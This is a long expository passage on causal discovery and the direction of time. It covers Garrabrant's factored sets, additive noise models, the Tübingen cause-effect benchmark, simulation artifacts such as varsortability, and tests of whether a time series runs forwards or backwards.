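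From this, the analyst can prove that X is strictly before Y. The real factors may not be among the 15 variables, because outcomes that look the same may differ in unobserved ways. Garrabrant therefore considers every model, meaning any factored set together with a function from its elements to the observed outcomes. X must be strictly before Y in every model that agrees with the orthogonality inferred from the data.

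In any such model, the histories of X and Z are disjoint. X can be computed from Y and Z, so its history lies within the union of their histories. Since the history of X shares nothing with that of Z, it lies within the history of Y. By the same argument with X and Z exchanged, the history of Z also lies within the history of Y. Z varies, so its history contains at least one factor, which is in the history of Y but not in that of X. X is therefore strictly before Y.

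The online forum post *a theory of structural independence* describes a version of this result for structural causal models. If X and Z are independent because of the model's structure, not its particular probabilities, then X must be an ancestor of Y in the causal graph. This holds in a model with only X and Y because, if Y came first, one noise term would determine it, and the disjoint histories of X and Z could not both fit within that single factor.

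An analyst using causal graphs could get the same answer by adding Z to the list of variables, since the algorithm would find the collider X → Y ← Z. But nothing in that method suggests adding Z, and adding the pair (X, Y) as well would destroy the result. The factored sets approach includes every variable from the start.

Garrabrant extends the example to a third bit. In terms of the noisy line, suppose someone forwards Y over a second line, which may flip 0s and 1s at different rates, and a bit W arrives. W depends on both X and Z but is independent of each of them given Y, and Y does not determine W. These facts imply that X is strictly before Y and Y is strictly before W. The pattern is the same as with colds, hay fever, sneezing and nose-wiping, except that one of the two initial causes, the flip, is a function of recorded variables rather than a recorded variable.

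The method's requirement may not hold for variables such as sleep and mood. The invented survey happens to satisfy it, because 10% of bad sleepers do not feel low and 10% of others do. Sleep is therefore independent of sleep xor mood, while mood is not, so the method puts sleep before mood. If mood affected sleep, this independence would be a coincidence, since it requires 0.18 × 0.08 to equal 0.72 × 0.02 exactly. But the two 10% rates are also a coincidence unless something makes them equal. Interference on a line may well flip 0s and 1s equally often, but there is no comparable reason for bad and good sleep to predict mood equally reliably. If the second rate were 15%, neither variable would be independent of sleep xor mood, and the method would give no order.

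Where the method works, it also gives a reason to prefer some variables to others. Garrabrant adapts a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose that a symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green, and that its digit and colour vary independently. People could replace "blue" and "green" with "grue", meaning a green 0 or a blue 1, and "bleen", meaning a blue 0 or a green 1, and still describe all the same symbols. But digit and colour are each strictly before grueness, which depends on both. This partly answers the objection that Pearl's order depends on the words people use.

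### Causal graphs and levels of abstraction

In 2024 Garrabrant and several colleagues generalized the approach in what they call factored space models. They call orthogonality "structural independence" and prove that it is equivalent to independence in every distribution that factorizes over the space. Their theorem generalizes the corresponding theorem for d-separation, the rule for reading conditional independences off a causal graph.

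Any structural causal model can be turned into a factored space by using its independent noise terms as factors. In the sneezing example, the history of colds is one noise term and the history of hay fever is another. The history of sneezing contains both of these and its own noise term, and the history of nose-wiping contains those three and its own. Colds and hay fever are therefore orthogonal, both come before sneezing, and sneezing comes before nose-wiping, which matches the order in the graph. In general, an effect's history contains its cause's history if every detail of the cause can make a difference to the effect. *The Metaphysical Structure of Pearl’s Theory of Time* gives this agreement between the two orders as the reason to call factored space models a theory of time in the same sense as Pearl's, but with a wider scope because they also order variables outside the graph.

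Total cholesterol is a variable of this extra kind. The harmful and protective types determine it exactly, and in general no causal graph satisfies both the causal Markov condition and faithfulness when it includes all the variables in such a relationship. In a factored space with the two types as factors, the total's history contains both, so each type is strictly before it. Whether the total exceeds some threshold is also a variable, and it cannot be after the total, because any factors that determine a quantity also determine every coarser version of it.

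Garrabrant hopes that the approach will eventually apply to continuous time. In Pearl's graphs, arrows link variables to their direct causes, but between any two moments of continuous time there is another, so nothing is a direct cause. Histories avoid this problem because they define only a relation of ancestry. However, continuous time requires infinitely many factors, and then a variable may have no smallest set of factors that determines it. Suppose the factors are an infinite sequence of bits, and the variable is whether infinitely many of them are 1. Any one bit can be left out without affecting the answer, so the sets that determine the variable have no bit in common. Their intersection is the empty set, which cannot determine the variable because the variable is not constant.

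Later work partly removes this restriction. *Countably Factored Spaces*, a forum post that follows up on Garrabrant's paper, extends histories, orthogonality and time to compact metric spaces with countably many factors. *A theory of structural independence* covers general families of independent random quantities. It allows histories to vary with the outcome, and two variables are structurally independent if and only if their histories are disjoint with probability one.

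These extensions do not provide a practical algorithm. Three bits have eight possible outcomes, which can be partitioned in 4,140 ways. If each partition is treated as a variable, there are about 71 billion ways to ask whether one variable is independent of another given a third. Even with perfect answers to all these questions, Garrabrant did not know in 2021 whether a computer could always decide if a given order follows. A search through ever-larger models may find one in which the order fails, but it cannot show that the order holds in all of them without a limit on the size of the models that need to be checked.

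### Medians and fair coins

One objection to the two-bit example is that its argument can give contradictory orders when both variables have probability one half. Let X be whether a person is taller than the median and Y whether the person is older than the median, in a population where 60% of the older half are also in the taller half. X and Y then differ for 40% of the people in each height group and 40% of those in each age group, so X xor Y is independent of X and also of Y. By the argument for the noisy line, height would be strictly before age and age strictly before height.

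The same thing happens for any two variables that each have probability one half, however strongly they are related. The two conclusions contradict each other, so no model fits both independences. If the analyst checks both, the method does not return a wrong order in this case.

Garrabrant replied that the inference applies to distributions in general position, meaning ones that are typical among those the factors allow. For the noisy line, the allowed distributions form a two-dimensional surface, with one dimension for p and one for q. Those with p = ½ form a line on that surface, so a distribution chosen at random from the surface has p = ½ with probability zero. Spirtes makes the same kind of argument about violations of faithfulness.

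The critic who raised the objection was not fully satisfied, because this surface is exceptional. Distributions over four outcomes have three free probabilities, so the surface has zero volume in the space of all such distributions. If two bits have a distribution in general position within that larger space, neither is independent of their xor, whichever came first. The appeal to general position therefore cannot show that the noisy line is typical, because it presupposes independent factors and excludes coincidences only among their probabilities. Garrabrant suggests using such surfaces directly. A model with n two-valued factors has only n free probabilities, while a distribution over m outcomes has m − 1. If m − 1 is larger than n, the distribution may contain evidence of its factors even when no two variables are independent.

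Exact halves are also more common than a random choice from the surface would suggest. They occur by definition after a median split and by symmetry in coin flips. Probabilities near one half also cause problems. If X has probability 0.49 and the line flips 20% of bits, the correlation between Y and X xor Y is only 0.016, and detecting it at the usual 5% level takes roughly 15,000 observations.

Garrabrant acknowledges that the framework has no reasonable way to handle the uniform distribution on four outcomes. This is the distribution of Pearl's two fair coins and bell, in which each variable is independent of either of the others but not of both together. Orthogonality cannot follow this pattern, because if a history shares no factors with either of two others, it shares none with their combination. In discussing the median example, Garrabrant distinguishes independence due to equal probabilities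 from independence due to disjoint factors, and accepts that the fundamental theorem does not cover the first kind.

Normal distributions have a similar symmetry. If A and B are independent normal variables with equal variance, then A + B and A − B are also independent. Either pair could serve as the factors, but treating both independences as structural leads to a contradiction. The same symmetry relates the pairs (X, Y) and (V, U) in the earlier time-series example, where one pair has independent shocks forwards in time and the other has them backwards. An analyst who considered every variable would find both patterns and could not choose between them. Finding both is better than inferring a direction that depends on the choice of variables, but it does not recover the direction of time.

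### Alice, Bob and the envelopes

Another critic argued that "before" here means only "depends on fewer basic facts". Suppose that ten envelopes contain unrelated numbers. In one story, Alice looks in three of them and Bob looks in all ten. In a second, Alice looks in three and tells Bob the numbers, and he then opens the other seven. In a third, Bob opens all ten and then tells Alice three of the numbers. If the numbers are the factors, Alice's knowledge has a history of three factors and Bob's has a history of ten in every story. Her knowledge is therefore strictly before his, even in the third story, where she learned everything from him.

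A more elaborate version makes the mismatch clearer. Bob opens the ten envelopes and an eleventh containing a random bit, which decides whether he tells Alice the first three numbers or the next three. Alice's knowledge now depends on seven envelopes and Bob's on all eleven, so hers is still strictly before his. But Bob's knowledge is the physical cause of Alice's, and hers can be computed from his.

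Garrabrant accepted the result and rejected the intuition behind the objection. In his view, the information in Alice's knowledge comes before the information in Bob's, and there is nothing further to say about when her knowledge occurs. He agreed that this order can differ from the order in physical time, and he attributed the difference to the level of description, since what Alice knows about the envelopes is a much coarser variable than the entire state of her brain.

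Adding noise to the example shows when the two orders agree. If Bob reads out all ten numbers and Alice occasionally mishears, her history contains his ten factors and her own errors, so his knowledge is strictly before hers, as it is in physical time. If he reads out only three and she sometimes mishears, each history contains something the other lacks, and neither is before the other. If he reads out three and she hears perfectly, the order is reversed. So the order matches physical time when a later state preserves everything in the earlier one and adds something random. The two can differ when detail is lost, as it usually is in messages, memories and measurements.

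If no information is lost or added between variables, they have no strict temporal order. In the Game of Life, individual cells have a sensible order, but the whole starting grid has every factor in its history, so no later grid can be strictly after it. The complete microstates of a reversible system all determine one another, so they have identical histories. This is one reason for the objection that the framework needs macrostates.

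### Whether a variable is more than its information

Garrabrant thinks his theory disagrees with Pearl's most about what variables are. For him, a variable is only its information content, so two variables with the same information cannot have different positions in time. In Pearl's approach, they can be separate points in a graph, with different causes and effects. Garrabrant objects that observation cannot confirm such a graph's choice of variables. Someone studying smoking, tar and cancer could replace tar and cancer with the total amount of harmful material in the body and the ratio of tar to cancer. The new pair contains the same information, but the resulting graph may be different.

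His view leaves out cases like the survey of sleep and mood when a heavy workload causes both. Workload and sleep then partition the population in the same way, so both are strictly before mood, even though only workload affects it. The result about ancestors in structural causal models cannot hold if a model may include an unrecorded variable like workload, because sleep is before mood but is not its ancestor.

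A defender of the information view can reply that workload and sleep are the same variable only because the set of outcomes is too small. If the set included nights when a researcher wakes people with light workloads, workload and sleep would be different partitions and could have different histories. This is a good reply, but it relies on outcomes that a passive observer never records. No analysis of the survey data could separate the two, so treating them as one variable is a reasonable account of what the survey alone can show.

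It is less convincing as an account of time. If a computer makes an exact backup of a file twelve hours after someone writes it, the file and its backup contain the same information, so neither is strictly before the other. Adding outcomes in which the copying fails would put the original first, but someone would have to observe those failures. The asymmetry in the noisy line came from such failures, which were independent of the original bit but not of the bit that arrived. Additive noise models apply the same idea to measured quantities, without assuming that variables are only information.

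## Cause and effect from the shape of noise

### Regressing both ways

In an additive noise model, Y = f(X) + N, where the noise N is independent of the cause X. The noisy line is the smallest example, since the received bit is the original bit plus the flip, modulo 2.

The same asymmetry appears in continuous quantities. Suppose that X is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, that N is equally likely to lie anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, and that Y = X + N. Whatever the value of X, the possible values of Y cover a range of width 1. But the width of the range of possible X values depends on Y. At Y = 0, X can lie anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5, a range of width 1. At Y = 1.25, X must be at least 0.75, because the noise adds at most 0.5, and it cannot exceed 1, so the range has a width of only 0.25.

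An analyst can apply this by regressing Y on X, which means fitting a function that predicts the average of Y from X. The residual is the part of Y that the prediction misses. The analyst tests whether the residual is independent of X, then swaps the variables and repeats the test. In the example, the forward residual is N, which is independent of X. No backward regression can leave a residual independent of Y, because subtracting a function of Y from X shifts the range of X at each Y but cannot change its width.

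The test has to detect more than correlation, because a least-squares residual is uncorrelated with its predictor in both directions. A common choice is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can detect any form of dependence if the sample is large enough. Another score is the entropy of the predictor plus the entropy of the residual, which is lower in the direction where the residual depends less on the predictor. In the example, the differential entropies add up to 1.00 bits forwards and 1.30 bits backwards. The difference of 0.30 bits is the mutual information between Y and the backward residual.

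### Why normal distributions have no direction

If X and N are instead normal, with the same variances of 1/3 and 1/12, regressing X on Y gives a slope of 0.8, and the residual X − 0.8Y is normal with variance 1/15 at every value of Y. "X is 0.8Y plus independent noise" therefore describes the data exactly as well as "Y is X plus independent noise". The two descriptions differ only in what they imply about interventions. If someone sets Y to 1, the average of X stays at 0 if X causes Y, but moves to 0.8 if Y causes X.

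In a linear model, the backward residual can be independent of Y only if the distributions are normal. The residual X − 0.8Y equals 0.2X − 0.8N, and Y equals X + N, so both are mixtures of the same two independent variables. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, two such mixtures can be independent only if X and N are both normal. Shohei Shimizu and colleagues showed in 2006 that non-normal noise identifies every arrow in a linear system of any size, if the system has no cycles and no hidden common causes. Their model, LiNGAM ("linear non-Gaussian acyclic model"), can distinguish A → B → C from its reversal, which conditional independence tests cannot do.

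A later algorithm, DirectLiNGAM, looks for a variable that is independent of the residuals left after using that variable to predict each of the others. It puts that variable first in the order, removes its influence from the rest and repeats the search on them.

### The identifiability theorem

A curved relationship between two variables can reveal which is the cause, just as non-normal noise can. Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues proved this in *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models* (2008). The result requires the noise to be additive. Otherwise, an analyst could always construct independent noise in both directions, as with the random numbers that reproduced the survey of sleep and mood in either order.

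Their theorem assumes that all densities are positive everywhere and that all functions are three times differentiable. Let π(x,y) be the logarithm of the joint density. If a backward model x = g(y) + noise fits, π is a function of x − g(y) plus a function of y alone. Dividing ∂²π/∂x² by ∂²π/∂x∂y then gives −1/g′(y), which does not depend on x. In the forward model, π = ν(y − f(x)) + ξ(x), where ν and ξ are the log densities of the noise and the cause. Both models can hold only if

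∂/∂x [(ν″f′² − ν′f″ + ξ″) / (ν″f′)] = 0

wherever the denominator is not zero. For a given function and noise, this is a linear third-order differential equation for ξ, so three constants fix any solution. The cause distributions that allow a backward model therefore form at most a three-dimensional family within an infinite-dimensional space. For almost any other distribution of the cause, only one direction fits.

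When f is linear and the noise is normal, f″ = 0 and both ν″ and f′ are constant, so the equation reduces to ξ‴ = 0. The log density of the cause must then be quadratic, which makes the cause normal. Conversely, if the cause and the noise are both normal, any curvature in f rules out a backward model.

A stranger exception occurs when X and N both follow the Gumbel distribution and Y = −X + N, because X is then also a curved function of Y plus independent noise. Another arises when the densities are zero in some places. If X falls in one of two separate intervals and f is constant on each, the data can form two square blocks that look the same with the axes exchanged. Kun Zhang and Aapo Hyvärinen later proved that all exceptions fall into five classes, and that none occurs if f takes the same value at two different points.

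### Geysers, shellfish and weather stations

Hoyer and colleagues tried the method on the Old Faithful geyser in Yellowstone, where each eruption comes before the wait until the next one. The model in which the eruption's length determines the wait passed the independence test with a p-value of 0.5, and the reverse model failed with a p-value of 4.4 × 10⁻⁹. But when they paired each wait with the eruption after it, both directions failed decisively, so the method gave no order for that pair.

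For abalone, a type of shellfish, the model in which age determines shell length passed and its reverse failed, even though the variance of length depends on age, which the model does not allow. For 349 German weather stations, the model in which altitude determines temperature had a p-value of 0.017 and its reverse 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. The correct model would also have failed at the 2% threshold the researchers used in their simulations. Later versions of the method mostly drop the threshold and choose the direction with the less dependent residual. This always produces an answer, but it assumes that one of the two models is right.

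The method also extends to more variables. In a simulation, w affected x and y, which both affected z. Conditional independence alone would leave three possible graphs, but the true graph was the simplest one that passed the residual tests. Testing every graph is feasible for up to about seven variables.

### Distorted scales and whole numbers

Recorded values may be a distorted version of a sum. Zhang and Hyvärinen's post-nonlinear model, Y = φ(f(X) + N), represents the distortion with an invertible function φ, such as the response curve of a sensor. The model also covers some multiplicative noise. If a positive effect equals a positive cause times independent positive noise, the logarithm of the effect is a sum, and φ is the exponential function. The analyst has to estimate both f and φ and undo the distortion before testing the residual.

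Jonas Peters and colleagues developed a version for discrete variables in 2011. Suppose X is the roll of a die, and Y is the roll plus 1 if a coin lands heads. For every roll, Y has two equally likely values. In the other direction, Y = 4 could come from two rolls, but Y = 1 and Y = 7 could each come from only one, so the backward residual depends on Y. The approach needs values that can meaningfully be added, so it doesn't work for categories such as blood groups and professions.

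### The CauseEffectPairs benchmark

Whether real mechanisms have additive noise is an empirical question. In *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014), Mooij, Peters and colleagues collected 100 pairs of variables from 37 datasets in fields such as meteorology, biology and economics, and gave reasons for the causal direction they assumed in each. The collection is widely known as the Tübingen pairs. They tested methods on the 95 pairs in which both variables are single numbers. Some of these pairs nearly repeat one another, such as the age of abalone paired with four different weights, so the researchers weighted the pairs to make each dataset count once.

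The original method of Hoyer and colleagues found the right direction for 63 ± 10% of the weighted pairs. Ranking its decisions by confidence gave an area under the curve of 0.74 ± 0.05, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was among the best overall results, but it is weak evidence. Mooij and colleagues compared 37 variants of the methods. They estimated that with so many comparisons, an accuracy of 65% would be statistically significant only with about 120 independent pairs, and they had the equivalent of 37.

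The results depended heavily on implementation. Replacing the HSIC test with one entropy estimator gave an accuracy of 69 ± 10%. Another estimator did worse than chance, and a third could not choose a direction for most pairs. All three worked well on simulated data. Rounding caused the problems with the real data, because a variable with finitely many values has a continuous entropy of minus infinity, and the estimators handle repeated values differently. The researchers also tested information-geometric causal inference (IGCI), which looks for independence between the cause and the function. Adding noise with a standard deviation of one billionth reduced the accuracy of two versions to chance.

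### Results from 2025 and 2026

The collection has since grown to 108 pairs, and *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) describes it as the only widely accepted real dataset for the two-variable problem. The causal directions come from expert judgement. *Causal Discovery via Statistical Power (CDSP)* (2026) points out that nobody established them by intervention and that some pairs may have hidden common causes.

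The accuracy of tests built directly on additive noise remains close to the 2014 figure. *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) reports accuracies of 66.3% and 54.1% on 98 pairs for two versions of a likelihood-ratio test. The pairs that the tests left undecided tended to have a strong linear relation, where curvature can help least.

Other methods have published higher scores, but on different subsets and under different rules. Stienstra (2026), in a preliminary working paper called *One Ruler*, ran several of them under one protocol, with no tuning and a forced answer for every pair:

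| Method | Accuracy under one protocol | Figure often quoted |
|---|---|---|
| SLOPE (shortest description by regression) | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| General-purpose file compressor | 74.7% | none |
| Comparison of regression errors | 70.7% | 77.5% |
| IGCI | 66.1% | none |

SLOPE's higher figure excludes pairs on which it abstained. The 77.5% for regression errors appears to be a copying mistake, since the closest number in the original paper belongs to another method on simulated data. The compressor, Stienstra's own baseline, has no fitted parameters. It sorts one variable by the other and measures how small the result is after compression. Its 95% interval runs from 63% to 85%, and on the 100 pairs that both it and SLOPE answered, the difference between them was well within chance.

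The regression-error method, applied to data on 194 countries, indicated that income affects life expectancy. Stienstra found that its accuracy falls to chance if the analyst rescales both variables to equal variance instead of equal range. Its answers therefore depend on the choice of scaling as well as on the data.

Another approach is to pretrain a neural network on simulated datasets with known causal graphs, so that it can map a new dataset to a graph in one pass. *FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes such a model, with 139 million parameters. On 102 of the Tübingen pairs, it chose the right direction for 76.5%, or 68.4% with the weights. SLOPPY, a regression method without pretraining, had the best weighted score in the comparison, 69.8%. DirectLiNGAM was right for 49.0% of pairs, about the same as guessing, so linearity seems to be a poor assumption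 for this collection.

Pretraining helps more clearly on larger graphs, but the gain is still modest. Across 14 real and partly simulated datasets, FoundCause had the highest average F1 score, at 0.531 against 0.516 for the runner-up. F1 penalizes both missing and spurious arrows. Instead of an explicit assumption about noise, FoundCause relies on regularities in its training simulations, which can include accidental ones.

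### How the order comes out wrong

The residual test can fail if the size of the noise depends on the cause. In the uniform example, suppose that Y is really the cause, and that the noise in X has a range of width 1 for middling values of Y and narrows towards the extremes. The joint distribution can be exactly the same as before, so the test will still indicate that X comes first, and a larger sample will increase confidence in that wrong answer.

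*Graph Dirichlet Energy for Fitting-Free Bivariate Causal Inference* (2026) includes results for a standard regression and residual test on four sets of 100 simulated pairs. The test was right for all 100 pairs when the noise was additive and for 60 when the cause also scaled the noise. It nearly always chose the wrong direction in the other two sets, and was right for only 3 pairs with scaled noise and invertible S-shaped functions and 5 with multiplicative noise. A method that compares quantiles, and so allows the spread to change, was right for at least 96 pairs in every set.

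A hidden common cause can make the test indicate a causal order where none exists. Suppose that unrecorded air pressure moves a barometer almost without error and affects wind speed with additive noise. The barometer reading is then nearly identical to the pressure, so the test will indicate that the barometer affects the wind. A hidden common cause does less harm when one variable does affect the other. The standard test was right for 82 of 100 simulated pairs with a hidden cause and 78 of 100 without one. But every pair had a true causal direction, and Mooij and colleagues do not claim that such methods can distinguish a causal effect from pure confounding.

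Stienstra tried to use the size of the compressor's score to distinguish direct causation from confounding. In simulations of 500 direct and 500 purely confounded pairs, the median score was 0.082 for direct pairs and 0.013 for confounded ones. SLOPE's measure of confidence did not separate them. The difference in compressor scores is promising, but it comes from one simulation design with matched distributions, and real pairs vary in many other ways that affect the score.

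Measurement error can reverse the inferred order. Suppose a cause determines its effect exactly, and one instrument records the effect precisely while another records the cause with independent random error. The recorded cause then equals the recorded effect plus noise, so the test puts the effect first. If both instruments err, usually neither direction fits. Every scenario in the simulations by Mooij and colleagues included some measurement noise, and HSIC-based methods still reached accuracies of 63% to 85% across the real and simulated data. But the researchers did not vary measurement noise separately from other violations, so these results do not show how much noise the method tolerates.

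Rounding creates false clues as well as numerical problems. The compressor was right for only 42% of pairs in which the coarser variable had 15 to 50 distinct values, and such pairs make up a third of the benchmark. When the coarser variable had more than 50 distinct values, it was right for nearly 80%. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026) notes that causes in the Tübingen pairs are discrete more often than effects. A method could therefore score well by treating the coarser variable as the cause, even though the coarseness reflects how people record ages and altitudes more than it reflects causal mechanisms.

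### Simulations that give the order away

With so few real pairs, researchers rely heavily on simulated data, especially for larger graphs. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) found in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that the usual simulations reveal the causal order by accident. Take a chain A → B → C → D in which each variable is 1.5 times the one before plus noise with variance 1:

| Variable | Variance | Share of variance that the other three explain |
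|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| B | 3.25 | 0.91 |
| C | 8.31 | 0.96 |
| D | 19.70 | 0.95 |

Each variable has the amplified variance of the one before it plus its own noise, so sorting by variance recovers the order without causal reasoning. Varsortability is the fraction of directed paths that run from lower to higher variance. In the simulations tested, it averaged over 0.94 for linear models and over 0.71 for common nonlinear ones. A baseline that sorts the variables by variance and then regresses each on those before it matched leading algorithms such as NOTEARS, which searches for a graph that minimizes squared error. Those algorithms failed when all the variables were given the same variance.

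In real data, variance depends on units, so recording a distance in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000. Using the same units for cause and effect does not solve the problem. For example, how far a darts player stands from the board affects how far the dart lands from the target, but the landing distance can easily vary less than the standing distance.

Rescaling the variables does not completely hide the order, because it leaves the explained share, in the last column of the table, unchanged. Reisach, Tami and colleagues showed in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (2023) that this share also tends to rise along the causal order. In the chain, sorting by it puts five of the six pairs in the right order, all but C and D. On a real dataset of 11 signalling proteins, its agreement with the causal order was 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. None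 of the algorithms they tried recovered the accepted protein graph well.

These accidents mostly help algorithms that fit by squared error. The residual tests for additive noise do not depend on units. *Composable Causality* (2026), a benchmark for time series, reports a varsortability of 0.93. Simple sorting achieved an F1 score of 0.93, against 0.99 for the algorithm that seemed to do best. The variance shortcut had no effect on the benchmark's scale-invariant methods, including a version of LiNGAM.

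Several groups have tried to repair the simulations. In *Standardizing Structural Causal Models*, Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues (2024) rescale each variable as soon as the simulation generates it, before it can affect the next. Variance then carries no information about the causal order, and the explained share carries little in sparse graphs. In *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation*, Herman, Wahl and colleagues (2025) found that in denser graphs this repair makes the explained share fall along the causal order. They argue that real systems should show a mild fall, and they propose another way to draw the coefficients.

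The shape of a causal graph can also reveal the order of its variables. In *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs*, Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) count each variable's relatives, meaning its ancestors and all of their descendants, including the variable itself. Every relative of a cause is also a relative of its effect, so the count never falls along a causal path. In the random graphs that researchers usually simulate, the count nearly always rises, and an analyst can estimate it by counting a variable's correlations with the others. The pattern held in all four repaired simulators they tested. In graphs from real applications, agreement between the count and the causal order ranged from 0.50 (chance) to 0.96.

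Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) conclude in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* that removing one accidental pattern introduces another. They simulated random graphs of 50 variables with non-normal noise, which meets DirectLiNGAM's assumptions. FLOP still outperformed DirectLiNGAM, although it uses only correlations and has to guess the direction of any arrow that correlations don't determine. Few arrows were left to guess because the random graphs had so many colliders. On chains without colliders, DirectLiNGAM outperformed FLOP. DirectLiNGAM also performed worse as the noise approached a normal distribution, and the researchers know of no theory for how large a sample it needs at a given distance from normality.

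They also question whether rising variance is an artifact. An analyst with reason to believe that variance accumulates in a system could state this as an assumption, just as others assume additive noise. I would need evidence about the particular system, though, and the evidence so far is mixed. Herman and colleagues cite measurements of river flow and of a laboratory apparatus with known causes, which lie at opposite extremes of sortability.

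## Telling whether a time series runs forwards or backwards

The benchmarks for two-variable methods rely on experts to say which variable is the cause. Time series don't need expert judgment, because almost every recording includes the order of its measurements. A researcher can hide the direction of a recording, test whether a method recovers it, and know for certain whether the answer is right.

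The cleanest recordings for this purpose are stationary, meaning their statistics do not change over time. Values at the end have the same distribution as those at the beginning, so no trend or build-up of disorder reveals the direction. Any clue must lie in how neighbouring values are related. A stationary process is time-reversible if, for every k, the sequence X(1), X(2), …, X(k) has the same joint distribution as X(k), …, X(2), X(1).

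The following series is not time-reversible. It starts with a random number between 0 and 1, and each step halves the current value, then adds ½ if a fair coin lands heads. From 0.6, the next value is either 0.3 or 0.8. The values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every step, and the correlation between neighbours is 0.5 in both directions. But only the forward steps are random. Doubling a value and dropping any whole-number part always gives the previous value, so 0.3 and 0.8 can both have come only from 0.6.

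### Fitting a model in both directions

Peters, Janzing and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting the Direction of Causal Time Series*, adapted the residual test for cause and effect to this problem. They assume that a series follows an autoregressive moving-average (ARMA) model:

X(t) = φ₁X(t−1) + … + φₚX(t−p) + ε(t) + θ₁ε(t−1) + … + θ_qε(t−q)

The autoregressive terms (φ) carry over earlier values, and the moving-average terms (θ) carry over earlier noise. The process is causal if each new noise term ε(t) is independent of all earlier values. The halving game is a causal process with a single autoregressive term, φ₁ = ½, and the coin as noise.

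The method fits one ARMA model to the series as given and another to the series in reverse. If the residuals look normally distributed, the result is inconclusive. Otherwise, the method tests whether the residuals in each direction are independent of the values that precede them in that direction. If exactly one direction passes, the method takes it as the true one. If both fail, the model does not suit the data, and the result is again inconclusive.

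The method chooses a direction only if one p-value is above a significance level, the other is below it, and the two differ by a minimum gap. P-values of 0.43 and 0.003 would normally lead to a decision, but 0.033 and 0.021 are too close together to be convincing. Making these two settings stricter produces fewer decisions and fewer mistakes.

In the halving game, the best linear prediction of the earlier value from the later one also has a slope of ½. If the later value is x, the residual is 1.5x − 0.25 when x is below ½ and 1.5x − 1.25 otherwise. This residual is uncorrelated with x, even though x determines it completely. Peters and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a simulated autoregressive series with uniform noise. The independence test gave a p-value of 0.67 forwards and 0.0001 backwards.

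### Normal noise and moving averages

Their theorem states that a causal ARMA process with a non-vanishing autoregressive part also has a causal ARMA model in reverse if and only if its noise is normal. The case with one autoregressive term shows why. If X(t) = φX(t−1) + ε(t), repeated substitution turns X(t) into a sum of shocks, ε(t) + φε(t−1) + φ²ε(t−2) + … The backward residual, X(t−1) − φX(t), equals (1−φ²)X(t−1) − φε(t), which is another sum of the same shocks. The Darmois–Skitovich theorem, which also has a version for infinite sums, implies that two such sums can be independent only if the shocks are normal.

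The converse is easier to prove. The mean and covariances of a normal process determine all its statistics, and in a single series the covariance between two values depends only on the time between them. The reversed series therefore has the same statistics as the original.

The theorem excludes pure moving averages because they have a suitable model in both directions, whatever the distribution of their noise. For example, if X(t) = ε(t) + ½ε(t−1), someone reading the series backwards can treat ½ε(t−1) as the new shock at each step, because it is independent of every value already read. The other part, ε(t), is then twice the shock from the step read just before. The backward series is therefore a moving average with weights 1 and 2 instead of 1 and ½.

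Having a model in both directions is therefore a weaker property than time-reversibility. *Is climate change time reversible?* (2022) describes a 1988 result by Hallin and colleagues that a linear process with non-normal noise can be time-reversible only if its weights are symmetric about a midpoint, apart from a possible change of sign. Weights of 1 and 1 meet this condition, unlike weights of 1 and ½.

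### Half-second pieces of brain activity

In simulations, Peters and colleagues varied the noise from strongly non-normal to normal and back. The method usually found the direction, except when the noise was close to normal. It worked best with Cauchy noise, which has such frequent extreme values that its variance is infinite.

A test on real data used electroencephalogram (EEG) recordings from 118 channels on one person's scalp. The first five seconds of each channel were cut into ten pieces, which gave 1,180 series of 500 values each. Up to 82% of the method's decisions were correct, but Janzing (2009) adds in *On the entropy production of time series with unidirectional linearity* that the settings behind this figure gave a decision for only about 4% of the series, or roughly 47. Looser settings gave more decisions, with accuracy that was lower but still better than chance.

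Guessing would be very unlikely to reach 82% if the 47 series were independent, but they are not, because nearby electrodes pick up much of the same activity and all the recordings come from one person. The result is good evidence that some real series have this asymmetry, but weak evidence of how common it is. Many series were left undecided because neither direction gave independent residuals, so a linear model was probably too simple for them. A separate collection of 200 series from fields such as finance, transport and crime also gave results above chance.

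The researchers compared their method with LiNGAM, a causal discovery algorithm for linear models with non-normal noise. To apply LiNGAM, they cut each series into short windows and treated the positions within a window as separate variables. With windows of two values, LiNGAM classified 1,100 of the EEG series but got only 46% of them right. It did best with windows of three values, getting 66% of the 451 series it classified right. Cutting a series into windows discards the dependence between windows, which may explain part of the difference between the two methods' results.

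### Several series at once

*The Arrow of Time in Multivariate Time Series* (Bauer, Schölkopf and Peters, 2016) extends the theorem to series that influence one another. Each observation is a list of values, and a matrix describes how each list affects the next. If the model has one such matrix and it is invertible, a reverse model exists only if every component of the noise is normal. For more complicated models, the paper proves only that some of the noise must be normal for a reverse model to exist. In simulations with five series, the test still worked when only one noise component was non-normal, so a stronger theorem may hold.

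Combining series can help. Bauer and colleagues tested quarterly economic growth in the United Kingdom, Canada and the United States from 1980 to 2011. The test gave no answer for any country alone, but found the right direction when it used all three together. This is a single success, and the same test gave no answer for daily returns on 50 NASDAQ stocks in any grouping they tried. They regard this as a strength of the test, because a model that fits badly leads to no answer instead of a wrong one.

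A computer-vision team had already applied a test of this kind to video. The team tracked moving points, predicted each point's velocity from its previous two velocities, and decided the direction by a vote across the tracks. With strict settings, the test classified only five videos, four of them correctly. With looser settings, it classified 101 and got 58 right, which is hardly better than guessing. At the time, the method had been proved only for single series, whereas a velocity on a screen has two components. Bauer and colleagues extended the proof to series with more than one component.

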